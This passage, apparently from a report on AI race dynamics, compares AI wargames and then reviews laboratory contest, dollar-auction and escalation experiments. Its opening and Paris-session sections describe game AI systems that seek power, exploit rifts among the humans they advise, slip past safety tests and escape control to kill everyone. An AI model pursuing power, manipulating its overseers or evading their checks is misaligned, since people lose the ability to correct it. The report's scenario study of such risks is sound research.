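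Missile strikes did destroy data centres in the second game, though the participant doesn't say who launched them. The strikes removed much of the world's AI computing power, which made Taiwan even more important because a month of its chip production now equalled a larger share of what remained. Wargames are useful for finding consequences like this, which are easy to miss when planning alone.

The failed pause also doesn't fully explain why the AI systems won. In the second game they sought power but kept to some ethical limits, and the American companies' safety tests missed this because they mainly checked for flagrant misbehaviour. The systems were also very persuasive and exploited disagreements between the humans who relied on them for advice. The participant wasn't sure that real systems would be so persuasive. If the systems had had different goals or been less persuasive, the same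 failure to agree might have ended much less badly.

### What two games can show

The difference between the two games could be luck. If the starting assumptions made no difference and every game had an even chance of producing a pause, there would still be a one in four chance of a pause in the first game and none in the second. Suppose the organisers ran four games of each kind and got a pause in all four with a cautious America and in none with a cautious China. Luck would then be a poor explanation, because there are 70 ways to pick which four of the eight games produce a pause, and only one matches that result.

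Repeating the games wouldn't be enough to settle the question, because they may differ in other ways. A team with a skilled negotiator may get a pause that another team wouldn't, and the AI player may draw more benign goals in one game than in another. The organisers would need to assign players to roles at random and either fix the AI's goals or draw new ones for each of many games.

An essay on wargaming in War on the Rocks argues that when a game has been played only once or twice, much of its value lies in how and why players reached their decisions. On that view, the reasoning about fallbacks is the useful part of the comparison, because other people can check it against real negotiations. The result of one pause in two games provides almost no information.

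The games also do not provide independent support for the group's plan. The AI Futures Project says tabletop exercises helped inform *AI 2040*, and the first game used a similar scenario. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. A game that begins with an unusually cautious and capable US government can help find weaknesses in such a plan, but it does not show how likely such a government is.

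### A warning in Paris, and a classified game

A TIME reporter watched 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers play a session of Intelligence Rising in Paris. Because it was the same game, the session doesn't test whether a different design would give different results, but the reporter's account adds specific decisions to the facilitators' general summary. About an hour in, the US team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator said this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

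In a later turn, with human-level AI within reach by 2027, no team spent anything on safety research. The moderator warned them that an AI catastrophe was now only a matter of time, but that the world might stand a chance if they worked together. The teams kept racing. One eventually deployed a system without being sure it was safe, and the system escaped human control and killed everyone.

The players' response to the warning is the most interesting part. The moderator decides what happens in the game, so the warning was about as reliable as one can be, and real executives will never get one like it. That makes it hard to attribute the race to ignorance. The players may have distrusted each other, as TIME suggests, or cared less about a fictional extinction than about losing. The chip ban's effect on Taiwan is weaker evidence because it was the moderator's own judgment.

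The US government has also run an exercise about the AI race. Sullivan told TIME that an exercise process he began in 2022 brought several departments together in the White House Situation Room. Officials tried to anticipate American and Chinese moves, partly by taking the roles of the two countries and playing against each other. They would have been much closer to the real decisions than most players in the public exercises, but the details are classified and Sullivan won't say how it ended.

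### Whether anyone would attack

The beliefs that divided the players in Two Moonshots may also affect the risk of war. The newsletter Import AI summarizes a RAND paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, as concluding that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. Telling politicians how much AI could change the world may help them prepare, but it may also give them a reason to strike first.

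CNAS recommends that the United States hold an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. If the United States were ahead at the time, the leader would be attacking the laggard, the reverse of what the race argument usually predicts. The exercise would need a live team playing China, because the decision depends heavily on how China would retaliate.

The table compares the exercises on the five claims about behaviour. "Not tested" means the design gave players no real way to show the behaviour.

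| | Intelligence Rising | Two Moonshots | Robot Insurgency | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Technology Strategy Roleplay | RAND | RAND | AI Futures Project |
| Roles | Two governments and two companies | One US committee | One US committee | Governments, companies, safety community and AI systems |
| Who moves | All teams | US players only | US players only | All sides |
| Runs described | 43 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
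| Actors overspend | Heavy investment, but no measure of overspending | Not tested | Not tested | No measure |
| Laggards take more risk | No comparison of safety work | Fear of falling behind led some to favour speed | Not tested | No comparison |
| Actors copy unsafe conduct | No separate finding | Not tested | Not tested | No finding |
| Agreements are rare or fail | Few agreements, usually broken | Some players wanted one, but nobody played China | Players wanted Chinese help against rogue AI, but nobody played China | One pause and one failure |
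| Trailing state attacks | In quite a few games | Some players weighed options that could destabilise a crisis | Not tested | Missile strikes on data centres, attacker unknown |

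## Laboratory contests: why people spend more than theory predicts

The exercises described so far couldn't show whether players overspend, because nobody knew the right amount to spend. Laboratory contests are simple enough for researchers to calculate it. Researchers have run these contests since the 1980s, and participants usually spend more than the right amount. In some experiments, participants would have earned more by spending nothing.

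In this research, a contest is a situation in which rivals spend resources to win a prize and don't get them back if they lose. Lobbying for a government licence works this way. Much of a race to build a new technology does too, since a company that comes second can't recover what it spent on electricity or its researchers' time.

### A raffle for a prize of 100

In 1980, the economist Gordon Tullock proposed what became the most studied contest. It works like a raffle in which players buy as many tickets as they like and one ticket wins, so a player's chance of winning is their share of total spending. A player who spends 30 out of a total of 120 has a 25% chance.

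Suppose $n$ players compete for a prize worth $V$. Player $i$ spends $x_i$, and total spending is $X$. The player's expected profit is

$$\frac{x_i}{X}V - x_i$$

Spending one more unit raises the expected winnings by about $V(X - x_i)/X^2$ and costs 1, so it pays to keep spending until the two are equal. If all the players are alike and each spends $x$, then $X = nx$ and the condition becomes $V(n-1)/(n^2x) = 1$. Solving for $x$ gives

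$$x^* = \frac{(n-1)V}{n^2}$$

The theoretical prediction is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own. It assumes that players care only about expected money. For a prize of 100, two players should spend 25 each. Each wins half the time, so each has an expected profit of 25. Four players should spend 18.75 each, for an expected profit of only 6.25 each.

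Overbidding means spending more than this equilibrium amount. If everyone overbids by 72%, two players spend 43 each, and each player's expected profit falls from 25 to 7. Four players spend 32.25 each, or 129 in total for a prize of 100, and each expects to lose 7.25. Players lose money on average when they all overbid by more than $1/(n-1)$, which is 100% for two players but only 33% for four, so the same tendency to overspend does more damage in a race with more competitors.

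In a two-player raffle for a prize of $V = 100$, spending more than 25 is a mistake for a player who cares only about money, whatever that player believes about the rival. The most profitable reply to a rival who spends $y$ is $\sqrt{Vy} - y$, which peaks at 25 when the rival also spends 25 and falls to 21 when the rival spends either 9 or 49. Companies often justify their spending by pointing to a rival's, but in this raffle a rival's spending never justifies going above 25.

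### Contests that the highest spender wins

In an all-pay auction, the highest spender wins for certain and everybody still pays. Two players competing for a prize of 100 can't settle on a fixed amount, because if both planned to spend 50, either could take the whole prize by spending 51. They could keep outbidding each other up to 100, at which point spending nothing would be better. In equilibrium, each picks an amount between 0 and 100 at random, spends 50 on average and expects no profit.

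In a rank-order tournament, the best performance wins, and performance depends on both effort and luck. Each extra bit of effort is also harder than the last, as the tenth hour of work in a day is harder than the first. Economists use tournaments to study promotions, in which employees work for a better job without knowing exactly how their boss will judge them.

*Experimental Research on Contests* (Sheremeta, 2018) gives a formula that covers both the raffle and the all-pay auction. Each player's chance of winning is their spending raised to a power $r$, divided by the sum of all players' spending raised to the same power. With $r = 1$, the contest is a raffle, and a player who spends 60 against an opponent's 40 wins 60% of the time. The same player wins 69% of the time with $r = 2$ and 98% with $r = 10$. As $r$ grows, the contest approaches an all-pay auction.

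Nobody knows the value of $r$ for AI. A slightly larger budget might reliably win if progress depends on computing power that any company can buy, but the raffle is a better model if progress depends on a few lucky ideas.

### How much people overbid

Millner and Pratt ran the first laboratory raffle contest in 1989. Their participants competed in pairs for $8, so the equilibrium was $2 each, but they spent $2.24 on average, an excess of 12%. Most later experiments found a larger excess. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) covers 30 studies, 28 of which found statistically significant overbidding. The median rate was 72%, and the rates in those 28 studies ranged from 10% to 256%.

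The review's table lists 39 versions of the contest, because some studies tested several. Median overspending is about 50% in the 18 two-player versions, so a typical pair still made money. In the 13 four-player versions it is 90%, far above the 33% at which four players begin to lose money.

Overspending varies too much between experiments for us to plug the 72% figure into a forecast. Two newer experiments used the same numbers as Millner and Pratt, with two players, a prize of 8 and an equilibrium bid of 2. *Impulsive Behavior in Competition* (Sheremeta, 2016) found an average bid of $3.62. *Strategic Thinking in Contests* (Bruner, Cox and colleagues, 2019) used tokens worth 50 cents and found an average bid of 4.01 tokens. Spending therefore exceeded the equilibrium by 12% in Millner and Pratt's experiment, 81% in the 2016 experiment and 100% in the 2019 one. Differences in procedure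 may matter a great deal. Millner and Pratt's participants played repeatedly and could watch each other's purchases as they happened, while participants in the newer experiments bid once and learned nothing until the end.

*Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments* (Chowdhury and Marini, 2024) revisits the 30 studies. Re-analyses of these studies consistently find that overbidding rises with the number of contestants. They also find that it first rises and then falls as participants' budgets grow relative to the prize. These analyses reuse the same data, so they don't count as replications.

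Only two studies in the 2013 review found no significant overbidding, and both gave participants small budgets. In one, four players competed for a prize of 72 but could spend no more than 20, and they spent 30% less than the equilibrium amount.

How much people overspend also depends on the type of contest. Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee (2024), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, report that people overbid in all-pay auctions with more than two players but don't consistently do so with two. They also cite the 2015 survey by Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta as finding that overbidding is generally lower in tournaments than in raffles or all-pay auctions. In many tournament experiments, average effort is close to the prediction.

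One possible reason is that in tournaments, each extra unit of effort usually costs more than the last, so large mistakes are expensive. If AI companies also have to pay more for each additional chip and researcher, results from raffles may exaggerate how much they overspend.

The theory gets the amount of spending wrong, but most of its predictions about what raises or lowers spending hold up, according to Sheremeta's 2018 review. Total spending rises with the size of the prize and the number of contestants, and it falls when luck matters more. Weaker players also spend less against stronger ones, which economists call the discouragement effect. A company with little chance of catching up may therefore cut its spending rather than make a desperate effort, though an experiment on spending can't show whether it would also take more risks.

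### Sixty rounds in Nottingham

Inexperience might explain the overbidding, since most participants have never played a contest before. In *Information feedback and contest structure in rent-seeking games*, Fallucchi, Renner and Sefton (2013) gave people an unusually long time to learn. They put 123 students at the University of Nottingham in groups of three, which stayed together for 60 rounds. In each round, every participant received 1,000 points and could spend any number of them to compete for a prize of another 1,000. A thousand points were worth 15 pence, and participants earned £9.40 on average for about an hour.

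In half of the sessions, the prize went to one winner by raffle. In the others, participants divided the prize in proportion to their spending, which gives the same expected profit without the luck. In both types of session, some participants learned only their own earnings after each round, while others also saw what their rivals had spent and earned.

In equilibrium, each group would spend 667 points in total, or 222 per person. The table gives average group spending in the last 30 rounds, after participants had plenty of practice.

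| | Saw only their own results | Also saw rivals' results |
|---|---|---|
| One winner by raffle | 1,110 points (166% of equilibrium) | 752 points (113%) |
| Prize divided by share of spending | 657 points (98%) | 794 points (119%) |

In the raffle without information about rivals, many participants kept overspending despite losing money for half an hour. Groups spent more than the prize was worth in 59% of the last 30 rounds, and 70% of participants earned less over those rounds than they would have by spending nothing.

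The raffle makes learning hard because sensible bids often lose to foolish ones. Participants who could see their rivals' spending learned from it and moved towards the most profitable response. When the prize was divided instead, participants could learn almost everything they needed from their own earnings, and they came to spend the equilibrium amount without seeing anyone else's results.

When the prize was divided, information about rivals increased spending. The biggest spender in a divided contest earns the most as long as the group spends less than the prize is worth. Participants tended to copy the top earner, which raised everyone's spending. This is evidence that people copy a rival's spending, but it doesn't show that they would copy a rival's unsafe conduct.

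In a follow-up, participants in a raffle could buy public tickets, which their rivals would see, or private tickets, which stayed hidden. Both kinds cost the same and gave the same chance of winning. The vast majority of spending went to private tickets, and groups spent 1,196 points on average in the last 30 rounds, about as much as when nobody could see their rivals' purchases.

The two experiments suggest that disclosure can reduce wasteful spending but that competitors won't disclose voluntarily. This gives some support for requiring AI developers to report, for example, their computing budgets. The evidence is limited because each condition had only ten or eleven groups and the prize was 15 pence. Disclosure could also backfire if the AI race is more like the divided contest, with several companies sharing the market.

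### Testing the explanations

A company with good analysts might avoid overbidding if it comes from mistakes, but the analysts may not help if it comes from a love of winning. In a 2016 experiment, Sheremeta tested several explanations for overbidding on the same 184 American students. They bid once for the $8 prize and then completed seven other tasks that measured such things as their attitudes to losses and their willingness to pay for a win worth nothing. Almost 80% of them bid more than the $2 equilibrium, and their average profit was 38 cents instead of the $2 predicted by theory.

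**Mistakes.** Before bidding, participants took a quiz on the rules, and those who answered more questions correctly bid less. Afterwards, they guessed what their rival had bid. About 91% had bid more than would have been most profitable if their guess were right, so misjudging the rival can't explain the overbidding.

Many people seem to bid half the prize because that feels fair for a 50% chance of winning. When Sheremeta described a $100 contest to academics at seminars, $50 was a very common answer. In Bruner and colleagues' experiment, the most common bid was also exactly half the prize.

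Overbidding also costs fairly little. Someone who bids 50 for a prize of 100 against a rival's 25 wins two-thirds of the time and has an expected profit of about 17, compared with 25 from the best possible bid. That difference is hard to notice when one person wins the whole prize and the other gets nothing.

An earlier experiment, described in Sheremeta's 2013 review, varied how large players' mistakes could be by changing the spending limit. Four players competed for a prize of 120, and in equilibrium each would spend 22.5. Some participants could spend up to 60 and others only up to 40. Random guessing would give averages of 30 under the higher limit and 20 under the lower one. The actual averages were 29.3 and 21.0, both closer to the random-guessing averages than to the equilibrium.

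This is good evidence that people overspend by mistake, because the researchers changed the limit themselves. It isn't conclusive, since the lower limit also stops someone who badly wants to win from spending 50 or 60. A larger budget could also make people feel richer and freer to spend.

**Some people may spend more because they enjoy winning.** Researchers measure this by offering a contest for a prize of zero, where any bid loses money. Nearly 47% of Sheremeta's participants still bid, and those who bid more for nothing also tended to bid more for the $8 prize. Some may have been confused, or may have thought the experimenter expected a bid. But confusion probably doesn't explain all of these bids, because it is fairly obvious that the best bid for a prize of zero is zero.

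The size of the bids suggests that this pleasure explains only part of the overbidding. Suppose winning feels worth an extra $w$, whatever the prize. In a two-player raffle, the equilibrium bid is then $(V + w)/4$ for a prize worth $V$ and $w/4$ for no prize, so the pleasure of winning should add as much to a bid for a real prize as people bid for nothing. In Bruner and colleagues' experiment, people bid an average of 0.59 tokens for nothing and overbid by an average of 2.01 tokens in the contest for 8 tokens. On this simple model, the pleasure of winning accounts for less than a third of the overbidding.

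Winning may feel better when there is a prize, so Bruner and colleagues also looked for a desire to win in another way. Their 188 students also played in teams of two, and each student sent their teammate a suggested bid and a written explanation. Two assistants sorted the explanations by motive, without relying on what participants had done in the other tasks. Students who emphasised winning, with messages such as "let's bet it all to make sure we win", bid about 1.9 tokens more when they played alone, after adjusting for the other measures.

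That is a large difference, but the assistants found this motive in only 22 and 29 of the 188 messages. If 15% of people bid 1.9 tokens more than everyone else, they raise the average by about 0.3 tokens, a small part of the excess of 2. A love of winning may explain the most extreme bidders better than the typical one. But the extreme bidders may matter most in an AI race, since one very determined company can set the pace for the rest.

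**Relative standing.** A player who bids 50 against a rival's 25, instead of matching it, lowers their own expected profit by about 8 and the rival's by about 17. That can be worthwhile for someone who wants to finish ahead. Two players who each care only about the difference between their earnings would both bid 50, and their combined bids would equal the entire prize.

In a separate task, Sheremeta's participants chose how to divide money between themselves and a stranger. Those who gave up a larger total to come out ahead, or to avoid falling behind, also bid more in the contest. But the correlation was weak (0.19), and it disappeared when the analysis included the other explanations.

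Replacing the human rival with a computer is a better test of rivalry, because there is no person to beat. Bruner and colleagues cite an experiment by Cox in which average bids were similar against people and robots, which counts against rivalry as the main cause of overbidding. Another experiment, described in Sheremeta's 2013 review, found less overbidding against computers, but the participants knew in advance what the computer would bid. That left them less to work out, so the result also fits the explanation that people overbid by mistake.

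**Impulsiveness.** Sheremeta's participants answered three trick questions, each with a tempting wrong answer that a little thought can correct. Those who got all three right bid $2.56 on average, and those who got none right bid $4.38. When Sheremeta put all the explanations into one statistical model, only the test score and the participant's guess about the rival's bid still clearly predicted bids. Sheremeta concluded that impulsiveness was the most important factor.

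That conclusion goes a little further than the evidence. Researchers can't randomly assign people to be impulsive, and a test of trick questions also measures care and mathematical skill. Someone who stops to check an answer is less likely to settle on half the prize, so impulsiveness may largely be a reason why people make mistakes. A badly measured trait can also appear unimportant in a statistical model that includes a well-measured one, even if both matter. Bruner and colleagues found the same link between impulsiveness and the bids participants made alone, but no clear link with the bids they suggested to a teammate.

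The link may also depend on what people are spending. *Contests with money and time* compares all-pay auctions where people bid money with ones where they bid extra time in the laboratory. Participants typically overbid in both, and their average earnings were negative. High scorers on the trick questions made better decisions with money but not with time.

Fear of losing money can't explain overbidding, because it should lead people to spend less. Nearly all of Sheremeta's participants disliked losses more than they liked equal gains, and even the most loss-averse bid more than $3 on average. The effect of overconfidence on spending is less clear. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, 2025) shows mathematically that people who overrate the effect of their own effort may spend more or less, depending on how overconfident they are and how many rivals they have. However,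 more overconfidence always attracts more entrants. Overconfidence might therefore draw too many companies into the race, even if each spends a sensible amount.

The evidence best supports mistakes as the main cause of overspending, with hasty thinking making them worse and the pleasure of winning playing a smaller part. This should make us cautious about applying the results to AI companies, which have more time and expertise than a student making one bid, although it isn't yet clear whether professionals do better. The lesson from Nottingham may apply more readily, because a company that trains a winning model can't rerun the year with a smaller budget to see if it would still have won, so it too may find it hard to learn that it is overspending.

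### What makes contestants spend less

Spending usually falls as players gain experience but tends to stay above the equilibrium. Chowdhury and colleagues report that in some contests with several stages, the gap doesn't shrink.

How people receive their money also affects how much they spend. In experiments by Price and Sheremeta, participants spent less when they had earned their budget than when the experimenter gave it to them. They also spent less when the money arrived in small portions instead of all at once. An AI company that has just raised several billion dollars from investors is more like the participants who were given their budget than those who earned it, though its investors may watch the money more closely than an experimenter does.

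Communication has a much larger effect. When Cason, Sheremeta and Zhang let two contestants or two rival groups talk to each other, the two sides usually agreed to spend almost nothing. Both sides gain from this, because two players who each spend 1 on a prize of 100 still each win half the time, and each expects a profit of 49 instead of 25.

Cheating on such a deal is tempting, because a player who spends 9 while the other keeps to 1 wins 90% of the time and has an expected profit of 81. People often kept to the deal anyway, which is evidence against the claim that competitors can't agree to slow down. In Intelligence Rising, by contrast, most agreements failed.

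Agreement was easier in the laboratory because there were only two sides, the prize was small, and neither side feared that the other would use the prize as a weapon. Repetition may also have helped, because a player who cheated could expect retaliation when the same opponents met again. A company that wins an AI race might never face another round.

People also find ways to avoid contests. In experiments by Kimbrough and Sheremeta, one player could offer the other a payment to avoid a fight, and participants learned to do this even when the agreement was not binding. In related work, pairs often settled their dispute with a coin flip, sometimes even when one player was stronger or was free to ignore the result. An AI race has no obvious equivalent of a coin flip, but a share of the profits or a guaranteed role in a joint project could work like a payment.

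Groups can spend less or more than individuals, depending on how they make decisions. In an experiment by Sheremeta and Zhang, pairs who discussed a bid and made it together spent 25% less than individuals. The partners seem to have caught each other's errors. But Sheremeta's 2018 review reports even more overbidding when groups compete and each member decides separately how much to contribute. Members want to help their own side and may feel hostile to the other.

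A company's board may resemble the pair that discusses its bid. A country in which companies, agencies and investors each decide how much to put into a national effort may be closer to the group whose members contribute separately. If so, describing the AI race as a contest between nations could lead to more spending than competition between companies would.

### Excess effort is not reduced safety

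Overbidding is effort beyond the amount that would maximise a player's expected earnings. When companies lobby for a licence, the extra effort is wasted, because the licence exists however much they spend. But research creates new things, and a losing company's discoveries may be useful to other people. Sheremeta's 2013 review notes that society may want more research spending for this reason. If drug companies overbid in a race to find a vaccine, patients could easily be better off.

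The participants in these contests also had no safety work to skip. They could overspend, but they couldn't release a dangerous product or hide a failed test. Economists treat misconduct in contests as its own subject, and Chowdhury and colleagues point to separate reviews of sabotage and of unethical behaviour. How much a company spends on a race doesn't by itself show how careful it is.

To conclude that overbidding is dangerous, we must also assume that extra effort to win comes at the expense of safety. Suppose a company has a budget of 100 and would sensibly spend 50 on making its AI more capable and 50 on making it safe. If it overbids on capability by 72%, it spends 86, which leaves only 14 for safety if the budget is fixed. But if investors provide another 36, the company can still spend 50 on safety.

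Even with a full safety budget, faster progress leaves less time to find problems before the next system arrives, and some research can't be hurried by hiring more people. But if customers or governments reward the safest developer, being safer helps a company win, and overbidding could increase safety.

In Fernández Domingos and Han's AI race experiment, the Unsafe option moves a company forward faster, so the rules assume that competing harder means giving up safety. A modified raffle could test that assumption. Participants would divide a budget between tickets and insurance against an accident that destroys the prize, and they could buy more of either with their own earnings. If the people who overbid in an ordinary raffle also bought less insurance than others, overbidding would be a warning sign about safety. If they bought just as much, it would mainly suggest that the race will be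 expensive.

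## Laboratory escalation and step-by-step races

A raffle contest ends once a ticket is drawn, but AI companies decide repeatedly how much to spend, each time knowing more about their own progress and their rivals'. Money they have already spent might keep them in a race they wouldn't enter today. A company that falls behind might give up or try something reckless. Participants in experiments have done all of these things, though many have just stopped.

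### The dollar auction, bid by bid

*The Dollar Auction game* (Shubik, 1971) proposed an auction for a dollar bill in which the two highest bidders both pay their bids, but only the highest bidder gets the dollar. Suppose Ann and Ben bid in steps of 5 cents, and Ben bids 25 cents after Ann bids 20. If Ann quits, she loses 20 cents. If she bids 30 cents and Ben quits, she gains 70. So she bids 30, and now Ben has the same problem. The table shows Ann's choice at four points in the auction.

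| Ann's bid | Ben's bid | Ann's next bid | If Ann quits | If Ann raises and Ben quits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | $0.25 | $0.30 | Loses $0.20 | Gains $0.70 |
| $0.45 | $0.50 | $0.55 | Loses $0.45 | Gains $0.45 |
| $0.95 | $1.00 | $1.05 | Loses $0.95 | Loses $0.05 |
| $2.95 | $3.00 | $3.05 | Loses $2.95 | Loses $2.05 |

Costanza (1984), in *The Nuclear Arms Race and the Theory of Social Traps*, describes two turning points in the dollar auction. The auctioneer makes money once bidding passes 50 cents, because the two bids together then exceed a dollar, and even the winning bidder loses money once bidding passes $1.

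Ann faces the same choice in every row, though. Compared with quitting, raising leaves her 90 cents better off if Ben quits, and 10 cents worse off if Ben raises too and she then quits. Raising therefore pays whenever Ben has more than a 10% chance of quitting, whether the bidding is at 20 cents or $2.95.

So the auction can keep going without escalation of commitment, because Ann can ignore her earlier bids and still have a reason to raise. This makes it hard to tell from a real company's behaviour whether it is escalating its commitment. A company that spends another $10 billion after losing $50 billion may be influenced by the money it has already lost, or it may have correctly judged that its remaining chance of winning is worth $10 billion.

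Bidding wars can even be a Nash equilibrium. Ødegaard and Zheng (2022), in *Trilateral escalation in the dollar auction*, show that when only two bidders remain active, the one behind can raise each time with probability

$$1 - \frac{2\delta}{v}$$

where $\delta$ is the size of a step and $v$ is the value of the prize. With 5-cent steps and a $1 prize, this is 90%. Each bidder then has a 10% chance of quitting at each turn, which is exactly the chance that makes raising break even for the other. Starting from a price of 10 cents, such a war passes $1 about 14% of the time ($0.9^{19}$).

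We should therefore expect a few disasters even from players who calculate perfectly, but not losses on average. Shubik had conjectured that the auctioneer could expect to collect more than the prize was worth, but Ødegaard and Zheng (2017), in *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction*, prove that this can't happen in any equilibrium. If bidders lose money on average, they are making mistakes or they want something besides the money.

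### How far people bid

Shubik wrote that total payments of three to five dollars were "not uncommon", in a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011). But he recommended playing the game at a party, when people were in high spirits and not inclined to calculate.

The psychologist Allan Teger studied the auction more systematically, in laboratories and classrooms, and reported the results in *Too Much Invested to Quit* (1980). In the passages Costanza quotes, people started bidding for many different reasons, but their motives became more alike as the price neared $1. They wanted to win back their money, save face, prove they were the best, or punish the other bidder for getting them into this. Each bidder tended to feel that the other was forcing them to continue and must be crazy, without noticing that the other was in the same position.

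Students and professors bid in much the same way, and some game theory experts bid more than $1. In classes of trainee military officers, the audience cheered bidders on past $1 and asked for more auctions, and bidding passed $1 in two or three auctions in a row. Evidently, the pressure to continue can come from spectators as well as from the rival. A government that has told its voters it is winning an AI race may face similar pressure from them.

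In *Competitive Escalation and Interventions*, Hafenbrädl and Woike ran the auction without an audience. Groups of four Swiss students passed a test on the rules, then bid anonymously on computers for 10 francs. The price still went above 10 francs in six of the seven groups, and the winners lost an average of 4.64 francs. This is far more escalation than the 14% predicted by the two-player equilibrium. In an ordinary auction on the same screens, where losers paid nothing, two people overbid, by 0.25 and 0.50 francs. So most of the escalation came from the rule that the loser pays, rather than from general excitement about auctions.

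Hafenbrädl and Woike repeated the auction with executives who had at least seven years' professional experience, and the price still passed 10 francs in four of seven groups. Seven groups are too few to tell whether executives do any better than students.

But many people stopped escalating once they knew what to expect. When the same students played again, only one group in seven went over 10 francs, and participants made a small profit on average. The executives improved less, with three groups in seven going over. New students who first saw a table of the earlier groups' losses did about as well as the students who had lost money themselves, and one group in seven went over.

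Asking people to set their own limit didn't help. Of the 28 students who did so, 24 chose a limit of 10 francs or less, but 11 later bid more than their limit, and one auction reached 111 francs. Hafenbrädl and Woike's explanation is that calm people can't predict how they will feel during a bidding war. If they're right, a company's private promise to stop at a certain budget does little to limit its spending unless somebody else can enforce it.

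The later online experiments had mixed results. In the largest, about 1,000 Americans bid for a 50-cent prize in various versions of the game, against a computer that copied the style of earlier players. The average highest bid in the basic version was 42 cents, below the value of the prize. In a smaller experiment with nearly the same setup, the average had been 65 cents, and Hafenbrädl and Woike can only guess at the reason. About 95% of participants in the basic version of the larger experiment lost money, but this is weak evidence about their behavior, because the computer kept bidding up to $1.10 and nobody could beat it at a profit.

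The remedies had much the same effects as before. Seeing other people's losses lowered the average bid from 42 cents to 34, while setting a limit barely changed it, at 43 cents.

A war of attrition is close to a dollar auction because both players pay for every moment they stay and the last one left wins. Hörisch and Kirchkamp tested such games in *Less Fighting than Expected* (2010) and found that participants tended to give up earlier than the equilibrium predicts. Stories about the dollar auction also tend to favour dramatic cases. In the best-known one, an executive class bid $2,000 for a $20 bill, but Hafenbrädl and Woike note that the winner didn't have to pay in full and the bidders may have guessed this.

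The auction resembles AI development in that losers can't recover what they spent and everybody can see roughly who is ahead. But a company that drops out of the AI race can still sell its existing models and rent out its data centres, so it loses less by quitting than Ann does. Costanza, who used the auction to model the nuclear arms race, acknowledged that countries don't know what their prize is worth, and argued that this makes it harder to stop bidding because they have more to misjudge. The uncertainty could also make it easier to stop, because bidders can decide that the prize is worth less than they thought.

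### Staw's failing division

Escalation of commitment is easier to isolate when there is no rival. In a 1976 experiment, the psychologist Barry Staw had business students play an executive who must give $10 million in research funding to one of a company's two divisions. The students then learned how both divisions had done over the next five years and divided another $20 million between the divisions.

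Students who learned that their chosen division had done badly gave it 64.8% of the new money, compared with 46% from those who learned that it had done well (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, *Escalation Bias*, 1993). The difference was smaller when somebody else had made the first decision. Staw interpreted this to mean that people put more into a failing choice to justify having made it.

Armstrong and colleagues point out that the students had too little information for either division to be the wrong choice. A student could reasonably think that a struggling division needed money more than a profitable one. The experiment is therefore evidence that responsibility changes decisions, but not that it makes them worse.

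The result has also been hard to repeat:

- Singer and Singer repeated the condition in which Staw had found the strongest effect, and their 96 participants gave the failing division 46%.
- Armstrong and colleagues moved the scenario to advertising and product design and made seven comparisons with 365 people. Averaged across the seven, participants gave their first choice 54% of the money after bad news and 55% after good news.
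- Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, writing in Economics and Business Review (2021), went back to Staw's wording with 365 Polish speakers, who simply gave more money to whichever product was doing better. They left out a step in which Staw's students wrote down reasons for their first choice, and this may have weakened the effect.
- *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) fixed its plan in advance and reports partial support for Staw.
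- FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, part of an online record of replications, lists one other attempt, from 2022, as mixed.

Given these results, the effect probably exists in some conditions, but it is too fragile to support a forecast about AI companies. The trick questions predicted overbidding in Sheremeta's raffle but not escalation among the Polish participants, which suggests that hasty thinking doesn't explain both.

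Staw's scenario is about research budgets, which is close to AI development, but it has no competitor and the money is imaginary. If an AI company keeps funding a disappointing line of research, fear of a rival is at least as likely an explanation as the pride of whoever approved it. To guard against pride, the company could have someone new decide whether to continue. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon tested that remedy in a working organisation and found conditional support for it (*An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions for the Management*).

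### Why a laggard should give up

The trailing bidder in a dollar auction can take the lead with a single bid, but catching up in most research takes longer. Harris and Vickers published the standard theory of such a race in 1987. In their model, two firms need to complete several steps to win a patent, and at each step they decide how hard to try, knowing how far each has got. More effort makes progress more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

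In a simplified version, the first firm to win two steps gets a prize of 100, and each step is a raffle like the ones in the previous section. We can solve it by working backwards from the end.

If each firm has won one step, the next step decides the race. Each firm spends 25, as in an ordinary two-player raffle, and expects a profit of 25.

When one firm is a step ahead, the leader gets 100 if it wins the next step and returns to a level race, worth 25, if it loses, so it has 75 at stake. The laggard gets the level race if it wins and nothing if it loses, so it has 25 at stake. In a raffle where the players have $a$ and $b$ at stake, the first spends $a^2b/(a+b)^2$ and the second spends $ab^2/(a+b)^2$. The same reasoning gives the spending at the start.

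| Position | Leader spends | Laggard spends | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the race | 16.4 | 16.4 | 32.8 |
| One firm a step ahead | 14.1 | 4.7 | 18.8 |
| Level, one step each | 25 | 25 | 50 |

(When the firms are level, the two columns simply show the two firms.)

Total spending is highest when the firms are level near the end, and it falls by more than half when one of them is a step ahead. The laggard nearly gives up because winning the next step would only draw it level, where competition is expensive. Its position is worth only 1.6, compared with 67 for the leader. In some versions of the theory, a laggard that is far enough behind stops investing altogether.

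If AI development works like this, competitors race hardest when they are close, and both sides can ease off when one has a clear lead. People who want one careful company or country to build a large lead and then use it to work on safety are relying on something like this prediction.

### Patent races with real people

Zizzo (2002), in *Racing with uncertainty*, tested the Harris and Vickers model in the laboratory and found only limited support for it. Level competitors invested more near the end of the race, as the theory predicts. But people generally invested more the further they had got, whether or not they were level, so the theory may not explain the increase. The gap between competitors mostly didn't have the predicted effect. Leaders invested no more than followers who weren't far behind, and the race didn't turn into a monopoly as the gap widened.

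So a modest gap seems to discourage people less than the theory predicts. An AI company a few months behind may keep spending as if it were level, which would leave the leader under more competitive pressure than expected.

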